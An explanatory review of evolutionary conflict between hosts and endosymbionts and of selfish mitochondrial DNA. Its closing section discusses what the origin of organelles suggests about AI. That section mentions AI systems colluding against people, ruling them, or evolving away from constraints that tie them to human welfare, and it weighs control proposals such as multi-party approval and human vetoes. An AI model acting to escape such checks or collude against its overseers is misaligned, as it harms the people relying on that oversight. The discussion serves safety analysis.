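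Movement between hosts helps selfish variants, since a variant that takes over one host can then spread to others. Lynch and colleagues show that this has the same effect as raising the number of competing endosymbionts from K to 2Nm + K. A single newcomer per generation in the whole host population is equivalent to two extra endosymbionts in every host. The balance point is now αN = β(2Nm + K), or

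N = β(2Nm + K)/α

N is on both sides, because a larger host population also sends out more migrants. Multiplying by α and moving the term 2Nmβ to the left gives N(α − 2mβ) = βK, and therefore

N = βK/(α − 2mβ)

The endosymbiont evolves to supply the host if there are more hosts than this number, and to exploit the host if there are fewer. If 2mβ is at least α, the endosymbiont evolves to exploit the host however many hosts there are.

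The table uses α = β = 0.001 and K = 1,000. The last two columns apply the model's formula for the long-run share of sites with the cooperative version, assuming mutation favours neither version.

| m | Hosts needed for the host to prevail | Cooperative share with 1,000 hosts | Cooperative share with 10,000 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | more than 1,000 | 50% | nearly 100% |
| 0.25 | more than 2,000 | 27% | nearly 100% |
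| 0.4 | more than 5,000 | 17% | 88% |
| 0.5 | no number is enough | 12% | 12% |
| 1 | no number is enough | 2% | nearly 0% |

Even a little movement changes the result. When m is 0.5, a host with 1,000 endosymbionts receives one newcomer every other generation, which is enough to keep the host from prevailing at any population size. When m is 1, adding hosts makes the endosymbionts more selfish.

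This sensitivity depends on α and β being equal. Since m can't exceed 1 in the model, a host that gains more than twice what the endosymbiont loses can always prevail in a large enough population. With α at 0.01 and β still at 0.001, a population of 125 hosts is enough even when m is 1. If β is instead ten times α, one newcomer per generation for every 20 hosts rules out cooperation. Lynch and colleagues chose their coefficients to cover a plausible range, from 0.0001 to 0.01, so we can't learn from the model which of these cases is typical in nature.

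Earlier work supports the mathematics well. Lynch and colleagues note that the geneticist Motoo Kimura derived an equivalent tipping point in 1983 for altruism in groups of a single species. In *A scaling law of multilevel evolution*, Takeuchi, Mitarai and Kaneko (2021) used a different model, in which groups grow and split but never exchange members. They confirmed that larger groups and higher mutation rates both favour cheats. In their earlier simulations of primitive cells, doubling the size of a group had about the same effect as quadrupling the mutation rate.

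The threshold formula contains no mutation rate because it assumes that each mutation spreads or disappears before the next one arises. When Lynch and colleagues simulated faster mutation, the endosymbionts became more selfish than the formula predicts. This happened because two lineages with different helpful mutations can't combine them without recombination. One lineage has to displace the other, so selection among hosts loses some of the mutations it would otherwise have spread. In some simulations, this turned cooperation into exploitation.

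### When each exploits the other

So far only the endosymbiont has evolved. Selection on the host's trait, *h*, is simpler because nothing opposes it. Hosts that extract more from their endosymbionts have more offspring, so *h* rises in any population large enough for selection to overcome chance. If endosymbionts often move between hosts, *s* falls at the same time, and each partner comes to exploit the other.

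Suppose α and δ are both 0.001, and each trait can range from −50 to +50. If the endosymbiont evolves to −50 while the host stays at zero, the host's fitness falls from 1 to about 0.95. If the host then evolves to +50, its fitness returns to exactly 1, and both genomes have changed as much as they can. Lynch and colleagues call this a stalemate and find that it often occurs, though an exact balance requires the two effects to be equal. A host with more sites for extracting resources than the endosymbiont has for taking them would still end up fitter than it started.

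The baseline is the moment when the partners became inseparable, so a stalemate doesn't show whether the host is better off than its free-living ancestors, which is the harder question about mitochondria.

Lynch and colleagues conclude that the evolutionary enslavement of an endosymbiont for the host's benefit requires "a narrow mix of population-biological features of both participants". The endosymbiont is more likely to exploit the host when there are many endosymbionts per host, few hosts, strong selection among endosymbionts, movement between hosts, and fast mutation or reproduction in the endosymbiont. Long-lived hosts are also at a disadvantage if endosymbionts move and mutate at the same pace as in short-lived hosts, because each host generation then receives more newcomers and mutations. An endosymbiont that makes room for more endosymbionts in its host, and so increases K, weakens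 the effect of chance and further helps selfish variants.

Calling the conditions "narrow" may be too strong for the simplest case. With strict inheritance from parent to offspring and α equal to β, selection favours the host as long as the population has more hosts than each host has endosymbionts. The simulations used 100 to 10,000 endosymbionts per host and up to 10 million hosts, so much of that range satisfies the condition. The conditions become narrow mainly when endosymbionts move between hosts, when selfishness benefits them much more than it harms the host, or when mutations interfere with one another.

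*Angomonas*, *Braarudosphaera bigelowii* and *Paulinella* avoid the problem by keeping K at one or two. An endosymbiont alone in its host has no others to outgrow, and if it can't move between hosts, it can multiply only as fast as its host does. Cicadas, by contrast, pass thousands of *Hodgkinia* cells to each egg. However, even a single endosymbiont can hold several copies of its genome, which could compete with each other.

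### Do the partners' interests always conflict?

The model assumes that any step that helps one partner harms the other, always by the same proportion. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that real benefits might level off while costs keep rising. Some mutations may also help both partners.

Wade and Drown (2016), in *Nuclear–mitochondrial epistasis*, modelled mutations of this kind. They followed a nuclear gene variant and a mitochondrial one that affect fitness in combination, each starting at a frequency of 5 per cent. When the combination was good for its carriers, each variant helped the other spread, and the rate of spread accelerated. When the partners' interests conflicted, change was much slower. Selection would therefore fix the cooperative combinations quickly and leave the conflicts behind, so biologists studying living cells might wrongly conclude that the whole history was one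 of conflict.

Wade and Drown found cooperation in more of the combinations they tried than conflict, but they chose the range of effects themselves, so this doesn't mean that most real mutations are cooperative. Their model also leaves out competition among the mitochondria inside a cell, which causes the conflict in Lynch and colleagues' model. Mutations that help both partners could make a host much better off than the stalemate suggests, but they would not stop a selfish variant from spreading inside it.

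### A host that can reward and punish

Frean and Abraham (2004) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about movement between hosts with an older model, described in *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations*. They wanted to explain why partners such as rhizobia and coral algae seem to gain so little, even though each new host picks them up from its surroundings. In their model, the host can adjust what it gives each endosymbiont according to what that endosymbiont contributes.

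Suppose that when either partner cooperates fully, it loses 1 unit and the other gains 4. If both cooperate fully, each has a net gain of 3. But the host can do better by giving nothing to an endosymbiont that contributes nothing, and slightly more than a quarter of the maximum to one that contributes fully. The endosymbiont then gains just over 1 unit and loses 1, so it still does slightly better by cooperating. The host gains 4 and loses about 0.25, for a net gain of about 3.75. Frean and Abraham call such a host a "miser".

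The simulation had 100 hosts with 25 endosymbionts each. The endosymbionts went through 25 generations each time one host replaced another, and each new host started with random endosymbionts. Misers soon dominated, and after about 20 host generations the endosymbionts' average gain stayed below a tenth of the hosts'. The endosymbionts gained less because they adapted so quickly. Inside each host they evolved towards whatever benefited them most under that host's terms, while the slower hosts evolved terms that suited themselves. Biologists call this advantage of the slower party the Red King effect.

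In Lynch and colleagues' model, fast evolution and movement between hosts both help the endosymbiont. This differs from Frean and Abraham's result mainly because Lynch and colleagues' host can't treat one endosymbiont differently from another. When Frean and Abraham made their hosts respond only to the average contribution, cooperation collapsed on both sides, because an endosymbiont that gave nothing received as much as one that gave everything. Enslavement in their model therefore depends on the host's ability to single out the endosymbionts that contribute. They suggest that a host might do this without monitoring each one, for example by releasing a substance that poisons only endosymbionts that fail to carry out a useful reaction.

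Frean and Abraham also give reasons to expect milder outcomes in nature. In their model, endosymbionts can't leave a miserly host, and a miserly host supports as many of them as a generous one does. Selection also becomes very weak when the host offers barely enough to make cooperation worthwhile, because cooperating then benefits the endosymbionts hardly more than refusing. A host that offers slightly too little loses their cooperation, so in practice it may have to offer somewhat more than the minimum.

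### Before dependence is complete

Lynch and colleagues start with partners that already need each other. *The Evolution of Dependence and Cohesion in Incipient Endosymbioses* (Athreya, Czuppon and Gokhale, 2025) models how that dependence might evolve. The model includes free-living hosts, free-living endosymbionts and joined pairs. Either partner can evolve to contribute more to the pair, but it then grows less well alone.

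Dependence evolved only if the environment could support enough pairs. For the population sizes in the main simulations, the paper's formula gives a minimum of 40. Neither partner became dependent when there was room for only 10 pairs, but dependence evolved when there was room for 50 or 500. How fast the pairs could reproduce made no difference.

The endosymbiont became fully dependent before the host did, because its larger and faster-growing population produced more mutations. What the host did next varied with the assumptions:

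| Assumption about joined pairs | Host's dependence once the endosymbiont is fully dependent |
|---|---|
| Partners only separate intact | Stops changing, usually short of full dependence |
| One partner can die inside the pair | Rises to full dependence |
| Partners can produce free-living offspring | Falls back to none |

When partners could die inside the pair, dependence also had to start above a certain level to increase. Athreya and colleagues conclude that a complete merger is "far from an inevitable outcome", even where selection acts on the pair as a unit.

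They also found that dependence evolves faster than joint reproduction. If so, many partners would come to need each other while endosymbionts were still moving between hosts. In the model of Lynch and colleagues, these conditions favour selfish endosymbionts. A young partnership might therefore have to survive a period of exploitation by its endosymbionts before selection favoured the host. Athreya and colleagues didn't test this, because they treat all the endosymbionts in a host as a single unit, with no competition among them.

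### Control over movement and division

Lynch and colleagues also keep the rate of movement between hosts fixed, although they expect hosts to evolve ways of reducing it. A host that shuts out newcomers benefits mostly later, when its endosymbionts have stayed less selfish than its neighbours', and selection for such delayed benefits may be weak. The endosymbionts' interests also differ from the host's. The 2004 article *Endosymbiosis* notes that they generally favour dispersal out of the host. But Zachar and Boza report that, in theory, the host's control over transmission drives the change to inheritance from parent to offspring. The host already controls much of what happens when its own cells divide, so it can influence which endosymbionts the next generation receives.

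Even after a host has shut out endosymbionts from its surroundings, sex can spread selfish ones to new lineages, because the endosymbionts of two cells mix when the cells fuse. *An Evolutionary Framework for Understanding the Origin of Eukaryotes* argues that this mixing would have favoured selfish endosymbionts, and that sex therefore probably evolved after mitochondria were established. Inheriting endosymbionts from only one parent limits the mixing.

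A host can also reduce β, the reward for selfishness, by controlling when its endosymbionts divide. An endosymbiont that takes extra food gains little if it can't turn the food into extra offspring. In the worked example with m at 0.5, no number of hosts was enough, but about 111 would be enough if control over division cut β to a tenth of its value. Such control can evolve in simulations. In *Intracellular signaling in proto-eukaryotes evolves to alleviate regulatory conflicts of endosymbiosis*, von der Dunk, Hogeweg and Snel (2024) forced two simple simulated cells to live together and let them evolve. In most runs the partners came to coordinate their division without exchanging signals, but in the run that produced the fittest cells, the host had taken full control of the endosymbiont's cell cycle.

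### How moving a gene to the nucleus changes the contest

The model does not include gene transfer, which may be its most important omission for mitochondria and plastids. Suppose a gene affecting how much food an endosymbiont takes has moved to the nucleus, and the endosymbiont has lost its copy. As with the gene for the ADP/ATP carrier, an endosymbiont then cannot outgrow its neighbours through a mutation in that gene. All the endosymbionts in the cell receive the same protein, so a mutation in the nuclear gene affects them equally and can spread only if it helps the host reproduce.

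In the model, β becomes zero for that gene, and K and m drop out of the formula. The threshold disappears because selection for selfishness inside the host has nothing to act on. With 1,000 hosts and α at 0.001, the host-friendly version would be present about 88 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent in the endosymbiont's own DNA without movement between hosts and 12 per cent when m was 0.5. Chance still matters in a small host population.

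Gene transfer could also break a stalemate. In the earlier example, the host's trait was at +50 and the endosymbiont's at −50. Suppose 100 sites control the endosymbiont's trait and 80 of them move to the nucleus, keeping the same effects. In a large host population, those 80 would evolve to contribute +40, while the 20 left behind would contribute −10. The host's fitness would rise from 1 to about 1.08, even though the remaining endosymbiont genes were as selfish as before.

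Zachar and Boza write that moving genes to the nucleus minimises selection among endosymbionts. *An Evolutionary Framework for Understanding the Origin of Eukaryotes* likewise describes gene loss, which protein import makes possible, as "a highly effective mechanism of conflict mediation".

Any reduction in conflict would come too late for selection to favour the transfer of a gene to the nucleus, because at first the endosymbiont still has its own copy of it. The same is true of escape from Muller's ratchet. Saving energy is a more immediate reason for genes to move. Kelly (2021), in *The economics of organellar gene loss and endosymbiotic gene transfer*, calculated that, for most of the genes that moved, the cell saves more energy by no longer copying them in every organelle than it uses to import their proteins. Butenko and colleagues add that a nuclear copy that works better than the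 original would spread by selection, and that further changes in the nucleus would then adapt to it. Whether a transfer spread for such reasons or by chance, the host would have gained control as a side effect.

Selection still acts at both levels on the genes that stayed in the organelle and on any variant of the organelle's DNA that the cell copies more often than the rest.

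## Do organelles still act against the cells that carry them?

The genes that stayed in the organelle can still evolve in ways that harm the host, because cells copy some variants of mitochondrial DNA more often than others. Biologists call variants that spread this way selfish mitochondrial DNA, although DNA has no aims. *Friend turned foe* (Sequeira, O'Keefe and colleagues, 2024) uses the label only for variants that bring the organism no benefit and have an advantage in being copied or passed on.

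### A deletion that persists in worms

The best-studied example is *uaDf5*, a variant of mitochondrial DNA that researchers found in laboratory populations of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. It lacks roughly 3,100 of the usual 13,800 bases, including all or part of four genes for proteins. Some of the missing genes are essential, so every worm with *uaDf5* also has normal copies, which make up for the loss. On average, about 60 per cent of the mitochondrial DNA in these worms is *uaDf5*.

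Gitschlag, Tate and Patel (2020), in *Nutrient status shapes selfish mitochondrial genome dynamics across different levels of selection*, measured selection inside worms separately from selection among worms. To measure selection inside worms, they followed 30 families, kept apart so that the worms did not compete. Embryos had a smaller share of *uaDf5* than their parents, but by adulthood their share had risen above their parents'. The increase was smaller when the parent's share was already high, which helps explain why *uaDf5* levels off.

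To measure selection among worms, the team put carriers and normal worms on the same plates. Carriers use less oxygen, have fewer young and develop more slowly, and over ten generations they became rarer in all eight populations. In populations of carriers alone, the share of *uaDf5* stayed near 60 per cent. Gitschlag and colleagues propose that the variant persists because the two kinds of selection balance.

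A host protein can shift this balance. Schwartz and Nance (2023), in *Germline TFAM levels regulate mitochondrial DNA copy number and mutant heteroplasmy*, engineered worms to make extra TFAM, the protein that packages mitochondrial DNA, in the germline. They did not measure TFAM levels, but worms without *uaDf5* had 25 to 30 per cent more mitochondrial DNA than usual. In worms with *uaDf5*, the share of mitochondrial DNA carrying it rose from about 60 to about 70 per cent.

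If the total also rose by 28 per cent in those worms, 100 copies would have become 128. The extra copying would have raised the number of defective *uaDf5* copies from 60 to about 90 and left the number of normal copies almost unchanged.

### A new deletion and its cost

Sequeira and colleagues studied a deletion that arose spontaneously in worms during an experiment designed to let mutations build up. The deletion, *meuDf1*, removes 1,034 bases, including parts of two protein genes. By the end of the experiment, about 82 per cent of the mitochondrial DNA copies in one line carried it. It could have become common by chance or because cells copied it more often. The line had also accumulated nuclear mutations, so the team first crossed its females with males from other stocks for 13 generations, which left worms with the altered mitochondria but almost none of the line's original nuclear DNA.

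The altered worms did worse than ordinary ones on every trait the team measured:

| Trait | Ordinary worms | Worms with *meuDf1* |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of offspring | 308 | 112 |
| Larvae that reached adulthood | 99% | 65% |
| Average lifespan | 14.8 days | 11.0 days |
| Time to reach adulthood | 47.6 hours | 66.3 hours |

The team then started six populations with 50 worms of each kind. After seven generations, they could no longer detect carriers in four of the populations, and carriers were rare in the other two. From the rate of decline, they estimated that carriers were 41 per cent less fit, a disadvantage that should reduce them from half of a population to about 2 per cent in seven generations.

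To find out what happened inside the worms, the team had to stop this competition, so they bred each generation from a single worm. They started 15 separate lines, each from a different offspring of a worm in which *meuDf1* made up 34 per cent of the mitochondrial DNA. The average share of *meuDf1* across the lines rose from 34 per cent in the first generation to 56 per cent in the fifth and 77 per cent in the tenth. Chance alone would have made the lines drift apart but left their average about the same.

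The same variant therefore spread inside worms and disappeared from populations where its carriers had to compete. The experiment does not show which DNA change gave the variant its advantage inside worms, because the molecules with the deletion also had a mutation in another gene, *nd4L*.

Selfish mitochondrial DNA also occurs in the wild. Wild strains of a related worm, *Caenorhabditis briggsae*, carry a harmful deletion that spreads when worms compete less with one another. *Inheritance bias of deletion-harbouring mtDNA in yeast* also cites common starlings in Australia, where one of two mitochondrial variants has a moderate advantage inside cells but lowers the birds' fitness.

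### Why cells copy defective DNA more often

Dubie, Katju and Bergthorsson (2024) note in *Dissecting the sequential evolution of a selfish mitochondrial genome in Caenorhabditis elegans* that experiments in this worm have not supported the idea that large deletions have an advantage because shorter DNA takes less time to copy. Changes to single bases can also spread about as fast as large deletions.

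The host's response to damage may be more important. *Selection promotes age-dependent degeneration of the mitochondrial genome* describes a proposal that working mitochondria trigger a feedback that slows the copying of their DNA. Defective mitochondria would not trigger it, so their DNA would continue to be copied. The worm protein ATFS-1 provides some evidence for this. According to *Emerging therapeutic strategies for mitochondrial DNA-related diseases*, healthy mitochondria break the protein down, but it builds up in faulty ones and helps the copying enzyme attach to their DNA. Faulty mitochondria tend to contain more mutant DNA, so the mutant DNA gets copied more.

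Worms with *meuDf1* had about 32 per cent more mitochondrial DNA than ordinary worms. The extra DNA may help a worm make enough ATP, but it may also help the deletion spread. The advantage also depends on how well fed the worm is. Gitschlag and colleagues found that *uaDf5* did not increase between embryo and adult when they diluted the worms' food a hundredfold. Its share of the mitochondrial DNA was also lower in well-fed worms with a defective insulin receptor, which respond as if they were starving.

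Other mutations affect copying directly. Korotkevich, Conrad and colleagues (2025), in *Selfish mutations promote age-associated erosion of mtDNA integrity in mammals*, sequenced the mitochondrial DNA of individual liver cells from mice and people. In two-year-old mice, many mutations were far more abundant inside single cells than chance could explain in the team's simulations. Several of the most abundant were in the region that controls copying and seemed to speed it up. These "driver" mutations also raised the share of any other mutation on the same DNA molecule. The most common mitochondrial disease mutation in people, 3243A>G, behaved like a driver too.

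Most of this competition doesn't affect later generations, because a mutation that arises in the liver, for example, dies with the animal. The competition may still contribute to ageing.

A selfish variant can also become more harmful over the generations. Dubie and colleagues studied another deletion, in the gene *ctb-1*, in a line of worms in which a single worm founded each generation. Its share rose from 38 per cent at generation 71 to 90 per cent at generation 96. The DNA carrying the deletion then acquired three mutations in a second gene, *nd5*, which further reduced the worms' fitness. When the team repeated parts of the experiment from frozen ancestors, the results suggested that two of these mutations had helped the deletion spread, though the team does not know how.

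### Mitochondria that abolish pollen

Mitochondrial DNA can also benefit from changing how its host reproduces. Most flowering plants are hermaphrodites, making both seeds and pollen, but their mitochondria generally pass only through seeds. In cytoplasmic male sterility, a mitochondrial gene stops the plant from making working pollen.

Suppose an ordinary plant makes 100 seeds and its pollen fathers another 100 on other plants. A plant without pollen has more resources for seeds and makes 120. A mitochondrial gene gains 20 per cent when the plant makes no pollen, because it enters 120 seeds instead of 100. A nuclear gene has a one-in-two chance of entering each seed that the plant mothers or fathers, so it leaves an average of 100 copies through the ordinary plant but only 60 through the plant without pollen. Selection therefore favours mitochondrial genes that abolish pollen and nuclear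 genes that restore it.

Biologists have identified cytoplasmic male sterility in more than 150 species, according to *Mitochondrial gene editing and allotopic expression unveil the role of orf125*. The genes responsible usually arise when mitochondrial DNA rearranges and joins fragments of existing genes to other sequences. *Paternal Inheritance of Mitochondrial DNA May Lead to Dioecy in Conifers* notes that few known cases involve the chloroplast. Conifers that inherit mitochondria through pollen could test the theory, because their mitochondria should benefit from female sterility. Female sterility does occur in conifers, but the paper reports finding no research on whether organelle genes cause it.

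The nuclear genes that restore pollen production are called restorers. Most encode proteins that recognise particular RNA sequences. The mitochondrion imports these proteins, and many of them then destroy or block the RNA from the sterility gene. Protein import therefore lets the host suppress a gene that it can't remove from the organelle.

Restorers spread most easily when sterile plants are common, because pollen is then scarce and any plant that makes it fathers many seeds. Once restorers are widespread, the sterility gene may have no visible effect, so a population of healthy hermaphrodites may still carry both genes from an old conflict. *Comparative genomic analysis of the compound Brassica napus Rf locus* explains that hidden sterility genes are often discovered only when breeders cross distant strains, which separates the genes from their restorers. Researchers have found one in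 thale cress, and *A Cryptic Cytoplasmic Male Sterility Unveils a Possible Gynodioecious Past* interprets it as a possible sign that the species once had both females and hermaphrodites.

Biologists disagree about whether sterility genes or their restorers evolved first. *Chicken or egg?* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an arms race in which new sterility genes appear and restorers evolve in response. As this account predicts, the parts of restorer-like proteins that have changed fastest under selection are the ones that touch RNA. But some restorers seem to have had another function first. Wild rice had versions of the restorer *Rf4* before it had the sterility gene that *Rf4* now counters, and maize needs its restorer *Rf2* for normal growth even without male sterility. Wang and colleagues think each account may be right for some genes. An existing protein could have suppressed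 the first sterility gene by chance and then changed as new ones arose.

David (2022), in *Extreme mitochondrial DNA divergence underlies genetic conflict over sex determination*, reported this kind of conflict in a hermaphroditic freshwater snail, although animals had long been thought to lack it. Some of the snails could not father offspring, and all of these had an unusual type of mitochondrial DNA. It differed from the ordinary type in the same population as much as mitochondrial DNA differs between snail groups that separated 475 million years ago.

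A later experiment followed populations of the snail *Physa acuta* in which restorers were common. The sterilising mitochondria declined quickly over 11 generations, with an estimated fitness disadvantage of about 20 per cent (*Cytoplasmic Male Sterility Declines in the Presence of Resistant Nuclear Backgrounds*, 2025). Fewer of the carriers' eggs hatched, though this accounted for only part of the disadvantage. When restorers prevent sterility, the mitochondria no longer gain from it but still seem to have some disadvantage, which could explain why they do not take over.

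### The mother's curse

A mitochondrial mutation that harms males can spread even if the mitochondria gain nothing from the harm. If only mothers pass on mitochondria, a mutation that makes sons infertile but leaves daughters healthy reaches as many grandchildren through the daughters as it would if the sons were fertile, so selection on the mitochondria doesn't remove it. Biologists call this the mother's curse. In plants, by contrast, mitochondria that cause male sterility do gain, because the loss of pollen frees resources for seeds.

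Some cases fit the idea well. Ågren and Clark (2018), in *Selfish genetic elements*, describe a mutation that causes Leber's hereditary optic neuropathy, an eye disease that mainly affects men. A woman brought it to Quebec in the seventeenth century, and it spread among her many descendants. *No evidence for strong cytonuclear conflict over sex allocation* reports a mitochondrial mutation in fruit flies that reduces male fertility but has no detectable effect on how many eggs females lay. Several nuclear backgrounds restored the males' fertility, so the host can evolve a remedy here too.

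These cases show that such mutations exist, but not that they generally build up in males. The best evidence for a wider pattern comes from fruit flies with the same nuclear genes but different mitochondria. *The influence of sex-specific factors on biological transformations and health outcomes* describes a study in which the type of mitochondria strongly affected the activity of about 10 per cent of the genes tested in males, but had little effect in females. However, a change in gene activity is not necessarily harmful.

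*Mother's Curse effects on lifespan and aging* reports evidence for the mother's curse in a few animals, including seed beetles, hares, mice and people, but most of the evidence comes from fruit flies. Studies of many of the same animals have also produced contradictory results. Nearly all of these species have sex chromosomes, whose effects can look like those of the mother's curse. The mother's curse is therefore well supported as a possibility, but its overall importance in animals is still uncertain.

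### What inheritance from one parent prevents

Sex can spread a selfish variant to new families by mixing organelles from both parents, and inheritance from one parent limits this mixing. In many animals the egg destroys the father's mitochondrial DNA after fertilisation, as *MtDNA deletions and aging* describes. A selfish variant then stays in the families where it arose, and selection can remove it when those families leave fewer descendants.

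This may not be why inheritance from one parent evolved. Ågren and Clark note that the explanation is widely held but disputed. Veeraragavan and colleagues also cite some evidence that a mixture of two mitochondrial types can be harmful even when neither is defective.

Inheriting mitochondria only from the mother keeps selfish variants from spreading between families, but it can't stop a new mutation from spreading within the family where it first appears. *C. elegans* inherits its mitochondria from the egg, and *uaDf5* and *meuDf1* still spread inside worms. Maternal inheritance also creates a new conflict, because sons and pollen don't pass mitochondria on. Male sterility and the mother's curse therefore result partly from maternal inheritance.

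### What the bottleneck prevents

Many animals reduce the number of mitochondrial DNA copies in the cells that will produce eggs. This reduction, called a bottleneck, makes a mother's eggs differ from one another. Suppose 20 per cent of her copies are defective and each egg's supply descends from ten copies drawn at random. About 11 per cent of the eggs will have no defective copies, while about 3 per cent will have at least half. If each supply descends from 200 copies instead, defective copies will make up between 12 and 28 per cent of the supply in nearly all the eggs. Selection can act more strongly in the first case, because some offspring are free of the defect and others are badly affected.

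Schwartz, Tsyba and colleagues (2022), in *Independent regulation of mitochondrial DNA quantity and quality in Caenorhabditis elegans*, found that worms reduce the number of copies of mitochondrial DNA in an unusual way. All of a worm's eggs and sperm descend from two cells in the embryo. Each cell pushes out a part of itself that contains many mitochondria, and neighbouring gut cells bite this part off and digest it. The two cells also digest some of their own mitochondria. Together, these processes cut the number of copies in each cell from about 400 to 220.

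The team does not know whether a low point of about 200 copies is small enough to act as a bottleneck. Offspring of the worm with 34 per cent *meuDf1* ranged from 22 to 48 per cent. Random draws of 200 copies would usually fall between 27 and 41 per cent, so something else probably added to the variation. Sequeira and colleagues measured the offspring as adults, and differences in copying could have widened the range by then.

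A bottleneck can raise the share of defective DNA as easily as lower it, so it helps only if selection then removes the worst-affected cells or offspring. Selection among worms could not do this in the *meuDf1* lines, because the researchers started each generation from a single worm. In the model in *Optimal Organelle Inheritance Strategies Under Different Changing Environments and Mutational Pressures*, selection among cells can compensate for a selfish variant's advantage when cells have few copies, but when they have many, the variant spreads and fitness drops sharply. In the two-level model of hosts and endosymbionts, selfish variants also did better when each host held more endosymbionts.

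### What selective removal prevents

A cell can also remove faulty mitochondria before they reach an egg. Schwartz and colleagues found that the share of *uaDf5* in the worm's two founding cells fell from 48 to 43.5 per cent. The share still fell in mutants that could not shed mitochondria to the gut cells, so shedding did not cause the fall. It also fell when the team disabled the cells' own digestion of mitochondria. But it did not fall without PINK1, a protein that marks faulty mitochondria for digestion in other cells. PINK1 must therefore reduce defective DNA in these cells in another way, which the team has not identified.

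The reduction did not last. *uaDf5* had risen to 53 per cent by the time the two cells had multiplied to about 20. The cells had removed mitochondrial DNA while making little or none, and *uaDf5* recovered once copying resumed. Schwartz and colleagues argue that even a small reduction could eliminate a new mutation present in only a few copies.

Fruit flies digest faulty mitochondria in their ovaries and restrict the copying of mutant mitochondrial DNA, which counters a selfish variant's main advantage, faster copying. But both methods may miss a mutation that only speeds up copying, at least until a harmful mutation on the same DNA becomes common.

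### Is cell death a remnant of early conflict?

Mitochondria also take part in killing cells. In vertebrates, an unwanted or damaged cell can destroy itself through a process called apoptosis. Proteins open holes in the mitochondria's outer membranes, and the electron carrier cytochrome *c* leaks into the rest of the cell, where it helps switch on enzymes that take the cell apart. Some biologists have suggested that this began as a way for the ancestor of mitochondria to kill its host.

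Killing its host could have benefited a bacterium that could move to another host, especially if the first host was already starving. A bacterium passed only from parent to offspring would have died with its host. The hypothesis therefore fits best with an early period in which the bacteria still moved between hosts. Such a period is plausible, but there is no direct evidence of what the bacteria did to their hosts then.

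The way apoptosis works today is weak evidence that the bacterial ancestors of mitochondria killed their hosts. Nuclear genes now encode cytochrome *c* and the proteins that release it, and *C. elegans* cells can undergo apoptosis without using cytochrome *c* as a signal. Bacteria have relatives of some enzymes linked to cell death, but this does not show that the enzymes once killed hosts. The host could also have started using leaked cytochrome *c* as a signal much later, because a leak indicates that a mitochondrion has broken.

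Whatever its origin, apoptosis now mostly serves the organism. Sequeira and colleagues list it among the processes that help animals control the quality of their mitochondrial DNA, since a cell's death also destroys the defective copies it carries.

### The limits of the remaining conflict

None of these variants brings a mitochondrion closer to independence. *uaDf5* needs the host's proteins to copy it and normal mitochondrial DNA to supply the products of its missing genes, so it can't replace the normal copies. *A battle for transmission* (Klucnika and Ma, 2019) points out that mitochondrial DNA also depends on the host to reach the next generation. A variant that harms its carriers too much disappears with them, as *meuDf1* did in most of the mixed populations. Male sterility has a limit too, because a population with no pollen would produce no seeds.

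But the conflict continues because mutation keeps producing new variants. In *C. elegans*, selfish deletions have affected 10 of the 12 protein-coding genes in the mitochondrial DNA. Plants still evolve new sterility genes, and a restorer for one may not work against another. Only organelles that have lost all their DNA, such as the shrunken mitochondria of *Giardia*, have no genes that could evolve against the host.

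## What have people argued about AI from the origin of organelles?

People have used mitochondria to predict opposite futures with AI. Optimists point out that the host and the bacterium came to need each other so completely that neither could turn on the other. Other writers see the same merger as a warning, because one partner ended up controlling the other, and if people merged with AI, the AI might be the one in control.

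*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) quotes the novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people as people depend on "the lower animals". But people eat many of the animals they depend on, so dependence alone would not guarantee kind treatment.

### The case for becoming one organism

The modern version of this hope rests on a process of elimination. AI could be humanity's adversary, slave, isolated adviser, ruler or partner. Adversaries fight until one side subdues the other. Slavery and isolation don't last, because companies and countries that give their AI systems more freedom outcompete those that don't. Under an AI ruler, people would have no power to object if it later had no use for them. That leaves partnership, in which people, institutions and AI systems form one hybrid organism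 that no part can run alone. Optimists cite mitochondria as evidence that such an arrangement can last.

They don't expect the dependence to arise by itself, and they propose building it in:

- No single AI model or organisation could move money, launch weapons or control infrastructure without cryptographic approval from several human-supervised systems that run different code.
- AI systems would work much better with decades of private data from particular groups of people, so abandoning those people would cost them much of their ability.
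- In training, a system could earn a high reward only with regular feedback from a wide range of people, who would also have a veto.
- Many competing AI systems would keep any one of them from running everything.

The elimination is weaker than it looks. Optimists exclude an AI ruler because people would no longer be agents, which is a good reason to avoid that outcome, but it might still be stable. The competition that supposedly ends slavery and isolation would also act on partnership. A bank that waits for human approval of every large payment is slower than a rival that doesn't, so optimists need to explain why these constraints would survive competition when the others wouldn't. Partnerships in nature can also last without a permanent merger. Bobtail squid and legumes still rely on bacteria that can live without them.

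The proposed mechanisms also differ in how much they make AI depend on people. Shared approval gives people a veto without creating that dependence, and it works only while they can enforce it. Endosymbiotic gene transfer suggests a weakness in the proposal about private data. The host needed an endosymbiont's gene only until it had a working copy of its own. Similarly, a model trained on decades of someone's data keeps what it has learned and needs that person only for new information. Competing AI systems would let people replace one that misbehaved, much as *Euplotes* replaces its bacteria, but competition could also favor the systems that need people least.

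### Would AI go on needing people?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, had already raised this problem while considering how a group of cooperating AI systems might police selfish ones. Such a group could also collude against people, so he wanted it to depend on them in a kind of symbiosis. But he doubted that this would be easy to maintain, because people would have little to offer a far more capable AI in return, much as people rarely cooperate with ravens. Mixed groups of people and AI systems would also lose to groups of AI systems alone, unless the people added something.

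Hendrycks acknowledged that unequal partnerships exist in nature, such as that between corals and their algae, but the algae make something the coral needs. People might have to create such a need artificially, for example by programming AI systems to function properly only if people are doing well. He expected evolution among AI systems to work against any such constraint, because systems could do things more efficiently without people. He still thought it might help in the short term, until relations between people and AI stabilised.

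Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, turned a similar objection into a bargaining model. People and an AI divide one unit of resources. If the AI doesn't care about people, a division can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

Here θ is the fraction of the AI's full productivity that would remain without human help, x̄ is the share of resources people need to keep working, and x_h is the share they need to be as well off as before AI.

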